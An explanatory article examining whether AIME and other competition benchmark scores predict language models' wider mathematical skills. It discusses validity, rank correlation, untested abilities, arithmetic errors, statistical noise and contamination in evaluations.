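# Do AIME and other competition benchmarks predict how well language models do other mathematics?

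## What is AIME, and what would it mean for its scores to predict other skills?

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a three-hour mathematics contest for high school students in North America. It has 15 problems, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Since 2024 it has also served as a benchmark for large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule. Developers routinely publish an AIME score when they release a model, and many readers take a high score as a sign of general mathematical ability.

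In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) writes that researchers commonly report benchmark results as if they were capabilities, so a model that does well on a set of mathematics problems gets credit for mathematical reasoning. Kearns points out that users and policymakers care more about whether a system can do mathematics than about any particular benchmark, because that ability decides whether it can file taxes, price insurance or teach children.

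### The exam

The Mathematical Association of America (MAA) runs the AIME as the middle stage of a selection process. Students first take one of two easier multiple-choice contests, the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC) 10 or 12. At least the top 2.5% of AMC 10 scorers and the top 5% of AMC 12 scorers are invited to the AIME. The best of these go on to the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) or its junior version (USAJMO), where they write full proofs for six problems in nine hours over two days. For the 2026 olympiad, the MAA chose entrants by adding 20 times a student's AIME score to their AMC score. The AMC is scored out of 150, so the AIME accounted for two thirds of the available points. According to the MAA's *2026 USAMO and USAJMO Invitations Determined*, about 11% of AIME participants qualified that year.

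Each problem is worth one point, with no partial credit. The problems get harder through the paper, and the first few are at about AMC 12 level, according to Art of Problem Solving's *American Invitational Mathematics Examination*. Calculators are forbidden, and pre-calculus methods are enough to solve every problem, according to an older MAA page, *AIME (American Invitational Mathematics Competitions)*. Even so, the median contestant has historically solved only 4 to 6 of the 15 problems, according to *AIME*, a results page from Vals AI, a company that tests language models.

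A problem from 1989 shows what the questions are like. The task is to find the whole number k that, when added to 36, 300 and 596, gives the squares of three consecutive terms of an arithmetic sequence. If the terms are a − d, a and a + d, the first two squares differ by 264, so 2ad − d² = 264, and the last two differ by 296, so 2ad + d² = 296. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives d = 4, adding them gives a = 35, and k = 35² − 300 = 925. The solution needs a good choice of unknowns but no advanced theory, and the numbers are small enough for pencil and paper.

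The marker sees only the final answer, "925", so a student who derived it, a student who remembered it and a computer that tried all thousand possible answers would each earn the same point.

### How a school exam became a benchmark

AIME is a final-answer benchmark, which means it is graded only on the answer, here a number, and not on the reasoning. This is a large part of its appeal, because a short program can do the grading and a random guess has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being right. *MAS-OPD* (2026), a paper on training language models, says that AIME's standardized answer format makes it convenient for automatic evaluation.

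AIME also provides new problems each year, which reduces the risk of contamination, the presence of test problems or close copies in a model's training data. The MAA has set two exams a year, AIME I and an alternate AIME II, with 30 problems in total. *USA* (2026), another paper on training methods, uses the 2025 exams because a model whose training data ends before they were held, on February 6 and 12, 2025, cannot have seen them. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) switched to the 2026 exams after a model from Anthropic's Sonnet line, set to low effort, answered two of the 2025 problems in about ten tokens (word fragments) each, too few for any hidden working. It used 755 and 1,627 tokens on the problems in the same positions in 2026. The researchers treat this as a sign that the model had recalled the 2025 answers, but not as proof that the 2026 problems are uncontaminated. The MAA has announced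 a 2027 exam with no alternate, so there will be fewer new problems that year.

To produce a score, an evaluator sends the model each problem with a short instruction. Vals AI told models to reason step by step and to put the final answer in a box, then extracted the contents of the box and compared them with the answer key. Models choose their words partly at random, so the same model may solve a problem on Monday and miss it on Tuesday. Evaluators therefore repeat the exam and average:

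score = correct answers ÷ (number of problems × number of runs)

The number of runs varies by evaluator. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes MathArena, an evaluation platform from ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT, uses four. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) uses eight and counts any response that reaches the model's length limit as wrong. *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026) uses 32. Formatting is another source of error. When MathArena's program cannot read an answer, it prompts the model to restate it. A second language model also marks every answer, and people review the disagreements (fewer than 1%). Thirty problems are still a small sample. *AIME 2026* (2026), from the public test collection Inspect Evals, lists GPT-5 nano at 76.7% (23 of 30 problems), with a standard error of almost 8 percentage points.

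Two other benchmarks, MATH-500 and HMMT, often appear alongside AIME. *From Solver Trajectories to Teaching Trajectories* (2026) describes MATH-500 as 500 problems from an older collection called MATH, ranging from prealgebra to precalculus. HMMT is the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament, a contest for advanced high school students. MathArena kept 33 problems from the February 2026 contest after dropping those that called for a proof or a construction.

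AIME scores have recently separated models better than MATH-500 scores. *ELBench* (2026), a benchmark for models used in education, found that leading systems scored close together near the top of MATH-500, while AIME had the widest spread of scores of any general test it included. The education model InnoSpark-235B scored 81.0% on MATH-500 but between 13.3% and 20.0% on the AIME exams from 2024 to 2026.

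### From 14% to 99%

Vals AI tested 96 models and settings with the same procedure, running each one eight times on the 60 problems from 2024 and 2025. The August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 13.96%, or about two problems in fifteen, which is below the median student's score. OpenAI's o1, from the end of 2024, scored 71.46%, or nearly eleven in fifteen.

Unlike GPT-4o, o1 is a reasoning model, which is a language model trained to write a long chain of working before it answers. GPT-4o used about 1,300 tokens per problem and o1 about 11,000. xAI's Grok 4 Fast shows the same effect within a single product, scoring 91.25% in its reasoning mode and 33.33% without it.

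Prices fell while scores rose. GPT OSS 20B, a small model that OpenAI released openly in August 2025, scored 86.04%, well above o1, at about 1/200 of o1's price per token. By April 2026 the highest score was 98.13%, and Vals AI archived the test because it no longer distinguished between new models.

Models soon scored close to 100% on the 2026 AIME exams too, which students took that February. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports 97% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, or about four wrong answers out of 120 across four runs. The model card *GLM 5.2 FP8*, which the makers of the open Chinese model GLM-5.2 posted on the sharing site Hugging Face in June, reports 99.2% for GLM-5.2 and 98.3% for GPT-5.5. In November, *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) repeated the 99.2% for GLM-5.2 and reported 97.7% for its own model, Beam.

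| Model | Date of model | Score | Papers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 13.96% | 2024 and 2025 | Vals AI |
| o1 | December 2024 | 71.46% | 2024 and 2025 | Vals AI |
| o3-mini | January 2025 | 86.46% | 2024 and 2025 | Vals AI |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 93.37% | 2024 and 2025 | Vals AI |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 96.68% | 2024 and 2025 | Vals AI |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 98.13% | 2024 and 2025 | Vals AI |
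| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 97% | 2026 | *Beyond Benchmarks* |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 99.2% | 2026 | Hugging Face |
| Beam | November 2026 | 97.7% | 2026 | *Beam Model Technical Report* |

The last three rows come from different problems and different evaluators, so the small dips among them are not meaningful. The table does show saturation, which means that leading models score so close to the maximum that the benchmark no longer separates them. *Beam Model Technical Report* compares Beam with seven other models but lists AIME 2026 scores for only two of them. The scores it does list are not very informative, since Beam is only 0.6 points ahead of a model called Inkling on AIME but scores 16.3% against Inkling's 5.4% on CritPt, a test of research-level physics.

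### Four kinds of validity

Psychologists faced this problem long before computer scientists did, because they cannot observe a trait such as extraversion directly and a questionnaire may not capture it. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language model benchmarks, uses their term "construct validity" for the degree to which a score provides evidence for claims about what the test is supposed to measure. For example, a test of solving quadratic equations might include only equations whose solutions are whole numbers between −5 and 5. A program could get full marks by trying all eleven candidates, without doing any algebra. Its score would be accurate but would not show that it can solve quadratic equations.

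Content validity concerns whether a test's items cover the important parts of the ability being tested. Bean and colleagues use AIME as an example. Students work without calculators, so the setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic manageable, as in the problem about k above. A model that does well with such numbers may still make mistakes with large ones, which language models are known to struggle with, and its AIME score would not show this.

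Predictive validity is how well a score predicts performance on other tasks. The MAA relies on it every year when it uses AIME scores to choose entrants for its olympiad, the USAMO. It assumes that students who find the right integer answers will also be good at writing proofs. One could test this assumption by comparing students' AIME scores with their later USAMO marks.

Discriminant validity is whether a test measures something distinct from what other tests already measure. Suppose a geometry test consists of wordy puzzles. If its scores correlate as strongly with scores on a reading test as with scores on another geometry test, it does little to measure geometry in particular.

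A benchmark can have high predictive validity but low discriminant validity. If AIME scores predicted a model's results on law exams, translation and coding just as accurately as its results in algebra, they would be convenient for anyone who wants a quick estimate of how good a model is. But this would also suggest that AIME measures overall quality, or just the size of the model, and little that is specific to mathematics.

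### Rank correlation

Most of the evidence on whether one benchmark predicts another consists of rank correlations. A rank correlation measures how similarly two benchmarks order the same models, where 1 means the same order, −1 the reverse order, and 0 no relation. Here are invented scores for five invented models on AIME, on a test of written proofs and on a test of optimisation problems, with ranks in brackets.

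| Model | AIME | Proofs | Optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 (1) | 40 (2) | 50 (3) |
| B | 90 (2) | 55 (1) | 30 (4) |
| C | 80 (3) | 35 (3) | 70 (1) |
| D | 60 (4) | 20 (4) | 60 (2) |
| E | 30 (5) | 5 (5) | 20 (5) |

The usual formula, Spearman's, starts from the difference d between a model's two ranks. Square each difference, add up the squares, and put the total into

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

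where n is the number of models. Between AIME and proofs only A and B swap places, so the sum is 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. Between AIME and optimisation four models are each two places out, the sum is 16, and ρ = 1 − 96/120 = 0.2.

The rank correlation of 0.9 between AIME and proofs measures only how similarly the two tests order the models. A model can rank high on both and still score much lower on the second, as Model A does with 95 on AIME and 40 on proofs. The correlation also depends on which models are in the table. Without the two weakest, D and E, it falls from 0.9 to 0.5. Today's leading models all score within a few points of each other on AIME, so choosing among them is closer to the situation with three models than to the one with five.

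### Three meanings of "predict"

The claim that AIME "predicts" mathematical ability can mean at least three things, and people often use evidence for one to support another.

It may be a claim about choosing between models, that if one model beats another on AIME today, it will also be better at some other skill. This is the meaning that matters to someone reading a leaderboard, and rank correlation is the natural way to test it. There are exceptions. In the results that *Beyond Benchmarks* published in spring 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview beat GPT-5.4 on final-answer competitions, 85.8% to 82.3%, but lost on the proofs of the 2026 USAMO, 74.4% to 95.2%. The USAMO has only six problems, and the researchers warn against using such small proof sets to compare models, so this reversal is only weak evidence against the claim.

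The claim that AIME predicts other skills may instead mean that when AIME scores rise across the field, gains elsewhere follow. The record gives this reading more support. In January 2025 OpenAI released o3-mini, which scored 86.46% on AIME in Vals AI's tests. Yet according to *Beyond Benchmarks*, no model available before that spring's USAMO, which requires proofs, reached even 5% on it. A year later GPT-5.4 scored 95% on the new USAMO, and GPT-5.5 then reached 98%. Someone who saw the AIME scores in early 2025 and expected models to improve at proofs next would have been right, but could not have predicted from those scores when it would happen. Models also seem to have succeeded at the contests roughly in order of difficulty. In a 2025 analysis of competition problems, Epoch AI, a research group, found that AI systems had solved all four problems it rated 8 for difficulty and neither of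 the two it rated 9.

A sequence like this does not show that skill at AIME caused skill at proofs. Developers changed a great deal about their models that year, and two skills that both improve will look related whatever the cause. AIME has also lost most of its value as an early signal, because a score of 99% can barely rise before the next advance.

The remaining meaning is that training a model in a way that raises its AIME score also improves its other mathematical skills. This is a claim about cause, so comparing finished models cannot settle it. Kearns notes that size predicts language models' performance so strongly that statistical estimates of their separate "capabilities" tend to end up measuring size. Large models may well beat small ones on both AIME and proofs, which would produce a strong correlation between the two even if training a small model on contest problems raised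 its AIME score without improving its proofs. To find out, researchers have to train one model on competition problems and test its other mathematical skills before and after.

The training question matters more now that AIME is no longer useful for testing frontier models. *Beyond Benchmarks* argues that such contests are now mainly valuable for evaluating smaller models and measuring the effect of new methods. Many of those methods use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards a model when an automatic check finds its output correct, typically by its final answer. AIME-style problems suit both this training and testing because their answers can be checked automatically. A rise in AIME scores after such training may therefore be a gain on the same kind of problem the model practised. *From Solver Trajectories to Teaching Trajectories* lists AIME, the AMC and MATH-500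 as "in-domain" benchmarks, meaning that they test the kind of task the model was trained on.

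## Which mathematical skills does a competition exam leave untested?

Whether practice on AIME-style problems helps a model elsewhere depends partly on how much of mathematics those problems cover. According to Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities*, a 2025 review that the developer xAI paid for but did not edit, solvers need to be fluent in an advanced high school curriculum and able to do fairly involved calculations without mistakes. The review rates AIME problems between 2 and 6 on a difficulty scale where 10 is the hardest problem ever set in a high school contest. Students have about twelve minutes per problem, so the best look for shortcuts, which Epoch AI considers the only part of the exam that involves creativity.

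One problem from 2025 takes the parabola y = x² − 4, turns it 60° anticlockwise about the origin, and asks where the old and new curves meet in the fourth quadrant. Language models write down the equation of the turned curve, substitute one equation into the other, and solve what results:

3x⁴ + 2√3x³ − 25x² − 6√3x + 40 = 0

A student can use symmetry to shorten the solution. The parabola is symmetric about the y-axis, so rotating it by 60° has the same effect as reflecting it in the line y = −√3x. Points on that line do not move under the reflection, so the curves meet where the parabola crosses it, which leaves only x² + √3x − 4 = 0 to solve. Every leading model that Epoch AI looked at solved the problem reliably, but none used this shortcut.

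A student who misses the shortcut in a competition problem may run out of time, but a model that can write tens of thousands of tokens probably won't. The same score is therefore better evidence of insight in a student than in a model, whose score may mostly reflect accuracy over a long calculation.

### What an integer answer rules out

The curves in that problem meet at a height of (3 − √57)/2, which is not a whole number from 0 to 999, so the setters told students that the answer has the form (a − √b)/c and asked for a + b + c, which is 62. Another 2025 problem involves counting the ordered triples of whole numbers from 1 to 729 whose cubes add up to a multiple of 2,187. The number of these triples is 885,735, so the setters asked for its remainder when divided by 1,000, which is 735.

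Devices like these let the exam test more mathematics than its answer format suggests, but they can't reduce a proof, an explanation, a new definition or a statistical model of hospital admissions to an integer. Questions with many acceptable answers, such as "construct a graph with these properties", also fit the format poorly.

The exam format also helps the solver. AIME answers are always integers, so a solver who gets 61.7 knows there is a mistake. The solver also knows that the problem has a solution and includes all the information needed to find it. A mathematician working on an open question does not know whether the statement is true, and an engineer often has to find out which measurements are missing.

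The problem about triples also shows how much a score depends on the tools a model may use. Epoch AI points out that the problem is easy with a short Python program but much harder by hand, and that no model it had data for had solved the problem without code. xAI had reported higher AIME scores for Grok 4 with Python than without. Epoch AI advises readers to disregard AIME scores achieved with Python, because the setters did not intend the problems to be hard for someone with a computer.

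### Subjects and kinds of work outside the exam

Every AIME problem can be solved with pre-calculus methods, so the exam does not test most of what a mathematics student learns at university, including limits, derivatives, integrals, differential equations, real analysis, abstract algebra, and statistical inference. The exam does include maximum and minimum problems, but none of them requires calculus.

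AIME also doesn't test approximation, since an answer that is off by one scores zero. An applied mathematician may need an integral only to within 1%, and has to judge which terms are small enough to drop. Herambourg, Siuda and Smietanska (2025) tested five leading systems on 500 everyday calculations in areas such as finance, health and physics. The systems got between 45% and 63% right. Rounding accounted for 35% of the errors and calculation mistakes for 33%. One of the five was ChatGPT-5, and GPT-5 scored 93% on AIME in Vals AI's tests. The comparison is rough, since the chat product may have reasoned for less time than the model Vals AI tested. The researchers work for Omni Calculator and used its calculators as the answer key, so some of the rounding "errors" may be differences of convention.

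The exam also omits some kinds of mathematical work entirely. Proof is the most obvious, and it has its own benchmarks, but other kinds have almost none. Epoch AI could not measure whether a model makes interesting conjectures, generalises known results or applies a technique from one field to another. MathArena's platform now includes proofs and research questions, yet *Beyond Benchmarks* still lists conjecturing, conveying ideas and working interactively with a user as gaps. Hardly anyone has the data to check whether AIME scores predict these skills.

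There is a little evidence on how well models explain their own work and check other people's. The human judges who marked the 2026 USAMO for MathArena consistently found GPT-5.4's proofs easier to follow than those of other models. They found that GLM 5 wrote long, hard-to-follow paragraphs and that Qwen3.5-397B often left out important details. Marking only a final integer does not measure these differences in clarity, which are separate from whether a proof is correct.

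MathArena also had three models grade the same USAMO proofs. Claude Opus 4.6's proofs earned 47.0% after human review. GPT-5.4 also gave them 47.0%, but Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview gave them 66.1%, and Claude Opus 4.6 gave its own work 58.9%. Gemini graded these proofs less accurately than GPT-5.4, even though it scored higher on final-answer competitions. With only six problems and three graders, this is weak evidence that final-answer scores don't predict how well a model checks proofs.

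### Convenient numbers

Bean and colleagues warn that success on AIME's easy arithmetic is weak evidence of how well a model handles larger numbers. They use AIME as an example of convenience sampling, which means building a test from items already at hand. They found convenience sampling in at least 27% of the benchmarks they reviewed. They recommend that test makers define the full range of tasks they care about and then draw items from it at random, or at random within each part of the range.

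*AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026), a study from Google, shows how a weakness with large numbers can stay hidden. It asked six models to add two numbers and write only the answer, with 100 sums at each length from 1 to 100 digits. All six became much less accurate as the numbers grew, and most already made some errors at 20 digits. In most of the wrong answers, the model had either misaligned the two numbers or got a carry wrong where a column added up to exactly 9 or 10. Together, these two mistakes accounted for 62.9% of GPT-5's errors and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

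About a fifth of columns are borderline. If a model gets each one wrong with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of getting through n of them is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Bie and colleagues found that this formula often came close to the observed pattern of carrying errors. Suppose p is 1%. A 75-digit sum has about 15 borderline columns, so the model handles all of them correctly 86% of the time. A three-digit sum has fewer than one on average, so the model's success rate is above 99%. This flaw would therefore barely lower a model's AIME score.

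Tools remove most of the problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro did far better when it could run code, and its remaining errors came from not using the tool or from miscopying the result. Written working also helps. Without it, most models can multiply three-digit numbers more than 90% of the time, but even frontier models can't multiply five-digit numbers, according to *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026). However, *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) found that the working can take 5,000 to 30,000 tokens for a single calculation.

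Ni (2026), in *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, measured how extra reasoning affects accuracy on elementary number tasks. When the numbers were unusually long, Gemini 3 got 63.4% right with minimal thinking and 85.0% with high thinking, which used 21 times as many tokens. On shorter numbers, it got 92.5% right with minimal thinking and 86.4% with high thinking. Among the models Ni compared, GPT-5.4 had the lowest accuracy on the bare number tasks but the highest (96.8%) on school word problems with altered numbers. The skills needed for bare number tasks and word problems therefore seem to be partly separate.

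The strongest models have improved a great deal since Bean and colleagues made their argument in November 2025. *Sketchpad* (Mohsenvand, October 2026) compared ten language models on 220 problems, which were sums of 10 to 1,000 digits and products of numbers with 2 to 20 digits. Every model received the same prompt and up to 32,768 tokens. GPT-6.1 Sol answered 217 correctly, Claude Opus 5.5 answered 216 and Gemini 4 Argon 207. All three got every product right and failed only on sums of 300 or 1,000 digits. An informal check, *LLM Mental Math*, also found improvement. In June 2026, three models got every test product right, including the product of two nine-digit numbers that no model had solved in May 2025.

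The worry about larger numbers is now mostly out of date for frontier models that have enough space to write out their work. Few people need to add thousand-digit numbers, but GPT-6.1 Sol's three wrong answers looked just like its correct ones, so a user would have had no warning.

Smaller models do worse. Five open-weight models in Mohsenvand's comparison scored between 149 and 199, mostly because they ran out of tokens, and Qwen3.5-27B scored 121. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) tested five much smaller open models on 16,991 multiplication problems, none harder than a three-digit number times a four-digit one, and made them answer directly. The best model got 60.8% right, and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which was trained specifically for mathematics, got 50.4%. The wrong answers were often close, and those of Qwen3.5-2B missed by 1.1% on average. AIME is now mainly useful for comparing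 smaller models, but its convenient numbers still make these models look better at arithmetic than they are.

### Pictures

Most AIME problems can be solved without looking at a picture. To test visual reasoning, MathArena uses Kangaroo 2025, an international multiple-choice contest for middle school students. Models receive each of its 168 problems as one image containing the text and the drawing.

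Kangaroo is much easier than AIME for people, but not correspondingly easier for models. According to *Beyond Benchmarks*, GPT-5.5 scored 94.9% on Kangaroo and 97% on AIME 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 72.3% on Kangaroo and averaged 78.3% across MathArena's final-answer competitions, including two sets of problems chosen because models had failed them. Kangaroo is also multiple choice, so some lucky guesses earn credit, which almost never happens on AIME.

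The MathArena researchers saw frequent mistakes on problems where the solver has to work directly with the image rather than first describing it in words. They suggest that models trained mainly on text may rely on verbal descriptions even where a person would look at the image.

AIME's geometry rarely exposes this weakness, because a model can turn a figure into coordinates and calculate. Epoch AI describes a mock AIME problem where this is much harder. Someone cuts a cardboard triangle into six pieces, flips three of them over and rearranges all six into a new triangle with a hexagonal hole. The solver has to find the length of the cuts from the sides of the hole. The official solution labels a diagram and applies standard facts about triangles, while working out the coordinates of every flipped piece would take a very long calculation. In mid-2025, no model in Epoch AI's data had solved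 the problem. Epoch AI expected that more computing power would be enough to solve it, which would raise the score without showing that the model had learned to visualize the shapes.

### Thirty-five abilities in three benchmarks

A more systematic way to find gaps is to list the abilities that make up mathematics and count how many test items need each one. *Beyond Scores* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) does this for MATH-500 and for the mathematics questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, and its successor, MMLU-Pro. It lists 22 kinds of knowledge, such as polynomials or integral calculus, and 13 kinds of thinking, such as finding errors or generalising from examples.

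They recorded the links in an item-ability matrix, a table with one row per item and one column per ability. A cell holds 1 if the item needs the ability and 0 otherwise. The parabola problem would have a 1 under analytic geometry and a 0 under statistical inference. A language model filled in the cells, and experts checked a random tenth of them.

A second table recorded which items each of 41 models answered correctly. From the two tables the researchers estimated a profile of 35 abilities for every model. For each ability k, their method calculates

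xₖ = qₖ × (aₖ − dₖ) × s

where qₖ is the 1 or 0 from the matrix, aₖ is the model's ability, dₖ is how much of that ability the item demands, and s is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. Abilities that the item does not need drop out, because their qₖ is 0. A small neural network turns the 35 values of x into a probability that the model answers correctly, under the constraint that more ability can never lower the probability. Training then adjusts the unknown numbers until the probabilities fit the recorded answers.

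The three benchmarks turned out to cover quite different mathematics. The table gives the share of items that need each of eight abilities.

| Ability | MMLU mathematics (748 items) | MMLU-Pro mathematics (1,351 items) | MATH-500 (500 items) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expressions and equations | 24.5% | 14.0% | 33.4% |
| Euclidean geometry | 4.9% | 4.6% | 14.6% |
| Combinatorial counting | 8.0% | 10.9% | 12.2% |
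| Integral calculus | 2.1% | 8.4% | 0% |
| Statistical inference | 0.4% | 7.3% | 0% |
| Error diagnosis | 13.8% | 9.6% | 4.0% |
| Abstraction and generalisation | 0% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Modelling real situations | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0% |

MATH-500, the closest of the three to AIME in subject matter, has the most geometry and no integral calculus or statistical inference. The last two rows are nearly empty in every column, so a model could do well on all three benchmarks even if it were very bad at turning a real situation into mathematics.

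The labels may not be fully reliable. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that matching items to abilities is partly subjective, and a few of the counts look strange. None of the 2,599 items has the label "procedure execution", which they define as carrying out computational steps accurately. Fifteen items in MATH-500 are labelled as differential calculus, although that collection is supposed to stop at precalculus.

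To test whether the profiles were stable, the researchers estimated each ability separately from each benchmark and compared the resulting rankings of the 41 models. The median rank correlation was 0.66, which is decent agreement. But the models ranged from the tiny Qwen2.5-0.5B to GPT-5.1, so differences in overall strength could produce much of that agreement, even if the profiles measured particular abilities poorly.

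The profiles also helped predict which unseen items a model would get right. Given one item that a model answered correctly and one that it missed, the method assigned a higher probability of success to the first about 77% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Some of that success may come from learning which topics are hard for every model.

The comparison between benchmarks covered only 19 of the 35 abilities, because the researchers excluded any ability with ten or fewer items in at least one of the three benchmarks. The excluded abilities include limits, integral calculus, statistical inference, vector spaces and graph theory. AIME also omits most of these subjects, so the 0.66 is not evidence that models that are good at contest topics are also good at them.

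AIME was not one of the three benchmarks, and it would be poorly suited to this kind of analysis because it has too few questions. Zhang and colleagues found that estimates were unreliable for abilities tested by fewer than ten questions. If a year's 30 AIME questions had the same mix of abilities as MATH-500, about four would involve Euclidean geometry, and only two of the 35 abilities would be tested by ten or more questions.

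## How precisely does an AIME score measure competition skill itself?

Thirty problems are too few to profile 35 abilities and are a small sample even for measuring one. Random error in an AIME score weakens its correlation with every other benchmark, which limits what we can infer from it about other skills.

### The error from a small set of problems

Suppose a model has probability p of solving an AIME-type problem picked at random. Each problem earns it 1 point with probability p and 0 points otherwise, so its average is p. The variance, which is the average squared distance from that average, is

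p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

Averaging over n independent problems divides the variance by n. The square root of the result is the standard error, the typical distance between the score and the model's true success rate:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

For a model that scores 90% on 30 problems, the standard error is √(0.09 ÷ 30) = 0.055, or 5.5 percentage points. A 95% interval is 1.96 standard errors either way, or roughly 11 points. For a model that scores 50%, it is 18 points either way. Narrowing the interval to 2 points either way at 90% would take about 860 problems, or nearly 29 years of exams at 30 problems a year.

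This method fails near the top of the scale. The interval around 90% extends to an impossible 100.7%, and a perfect score gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that the model's true accuracy is certain to be 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) names AIME among the tests that are too small for the method. In the paper's simulations with 100 questions, the method's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The paper recommends alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which stays between 0% and 100%. For 27 correct answers out of 30, it runs from 74% to 97%, and for 30 out of 30, it runs from 89% to 100%.

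### What repeated runs fix

Averaging over several runs removes only part of the error. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) splits the total variance into prediction noise and data noise. Prediction noise is the random variation in a model's answers to a given problem. Data noise comes from the choice of problems, because another equally good set of 30 might have suited the model better or worse.

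Take an invented model that always solves 24 of the 30 problems and solves each of the other six half the time. Its average score is 90%, and its total variance per problem is 0.09, as before. Of this, 0.05 is prediction noise from the six uncertain problems and 0.04 is data noise. Averaging over K runs divides only the prediction noise by K:

standard error = √((0.04 + 0.05 ÷ K) ÷ 30)

| Runs | Standard error (points) | 95% interval (points) |
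|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | ±10.7 |
| 4 | 4.2 | ±8.2 |
| 8 | 3.9 | ±7.7 |
| 32 | 3.7 | ±7.3 |
| No limit | 3.7 | ±7.2 |

Even unlimited runs would leave an uncertainty of about 7 points. This matters because people who quote AIME scores nearly always mean to describe a more general skill. It wouldn't matter to someone who cares only about these 30 problems. Wang compares that case to a driving theory test with published questions, where the whole aim is to know those questions.

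Published intervals do not always include the uncertainty from the choice of problems. In the original *MathArena* study, Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) tested over 50 models on 162 problems from seven competitions, with four answers to each final-answer problem. They treated all the answers as independent when calculating accuracy intervals. On an AIME with 120 answers, that gives ±5.4 points at 90%, compared with ±8.2 for the invented model above. They also drew 100 answers per problem from four models and formed 25 separate four-run scores for each model. Each model's scores were close together, which is good evidence that four runs are enough to keep random variation in the answers small. This test does not measure the uncertainty from the choice of problems, because the problems were the same every time.

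Chance has a large effect on the score from a single run. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine small open models 20 times each, changing only the random seed, the number that initializes a model's random choice of words. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. The upper figure looks more like the gap between a model's best and worst runs, because the standard deviation of a score based on 30 independent answers can't exceed 9.1 points. In their main AIME 2024 results, the standard deviations are about 2 to 9 points for models that scored above 10%. The researchers recommend at least ten runs.

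Some published gains mostly disappeared when measured this way. The developers of Open-RS trained a small DeepSeek model further with reinforcement learning and reported that the three resulting versions gained 10 to 15 points on contest benchmarks. Over ten runs of AIME 2024, Hochlehnert and colleagues measured average scores of 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7% for these versions, compared with 28.7% for the original model.

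Averaging a score over several runs reduces the noise but doesn't remove it. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) repeated an eight-run average three times for Qwen3-1.7B on AIME 2024 and got 43.8%, 47.5% and 42.9%. In *TGRL* (2026), 16-run averages on contest benchmarks typically had a standard deviation of 1 to 4 points. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) found a standard deviation of 0.7 to 1.2 points for 32-run averages on AIME, and therefore treats a difference of a point or less as noise.

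The meaning of "±1" next to an AIME score varies between reports. It may cover only the variation between repeated runs of the same model on the same 30 problems. It may also be narrower than a 95% interval. For example, Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on its mock AIME, and its benchmarking pages plot one standard error either side of the score. An interval of that width contains the true value only about two thirds of the time.

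### Settings

Running a test more times does not correct for settings that are bad for a model. Hochlehnert and colleagues varied the temperature, which controls how often a model picks less likely words, and saw average scores move by up to 15 points. Higher temperatures tended to give better but less stable scores. Leaving out the chat template, the standard markers around a user's message, also lowered the scores of models trained to follow instructions.

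AIME scores also varied with the hardware used. Across five computer clusters, one Open-RS model's AIME 2024 score varied by up to 8 points and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's by up to 6. Each score was an average of ten runs, and five such averages would span 3 or 4 points by chance alone, so hardware probably explains only part of the variation. The evidence on software is weaker. Two evaluation programs gave one model the same score (26.6%) but gave another 22.2% and 17.7%, and with three runs each, that gap may well be due to chance.

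Token limits can affect scores more. *DoubtLess* (2026) allowed 32,768 tokens of reasoning and gave unfinished runs a score of zero. On AIME 2025, 13% of runs reached the limit, compared with 3% on AIME 2024. Some of these runs would have ended in a wrong answer anyway, but a limit like this lowers scores for models that reason at length and on exams that require it.

Outside evaluators also depend on the companies that host the models. According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, bugs and instabilities at these providers are the biggest source of evaluation errors. The MathArena team looks for suspiciously short outputs and may rerun a model through another provider if they find many. Careful evaluators can still get very different scores. Anthropic reported 65% for its October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, while Epoch AI measured 55%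 over 16 runs. Epoch AI attributes the gap to differences in settings but could not identify which ones, because developers often do not publish their prompt and temperature.

### Old papers and new ones

Contamination makes scores too high rather than just uncertain. The simplest way to look for it is to compare results on old exams, which a model may have seen in training, with results on new ones. On its *AIME Benchmark* page in spring 2025, Vals AI called it suspicious that models did significantly better on the 2024 exams than on the 2025 exams.

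AIME exams differ in difficulty. *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) reports several models' scores by exam year from 1983 to 2025, with five runs each. Most models did much worse than usual on the 2025 exams, but they also did much worse on the 1994 exams, which had been public for three decades. A low score on a recent exam is therefore weak evidence that scores on older exams reflect memorization.

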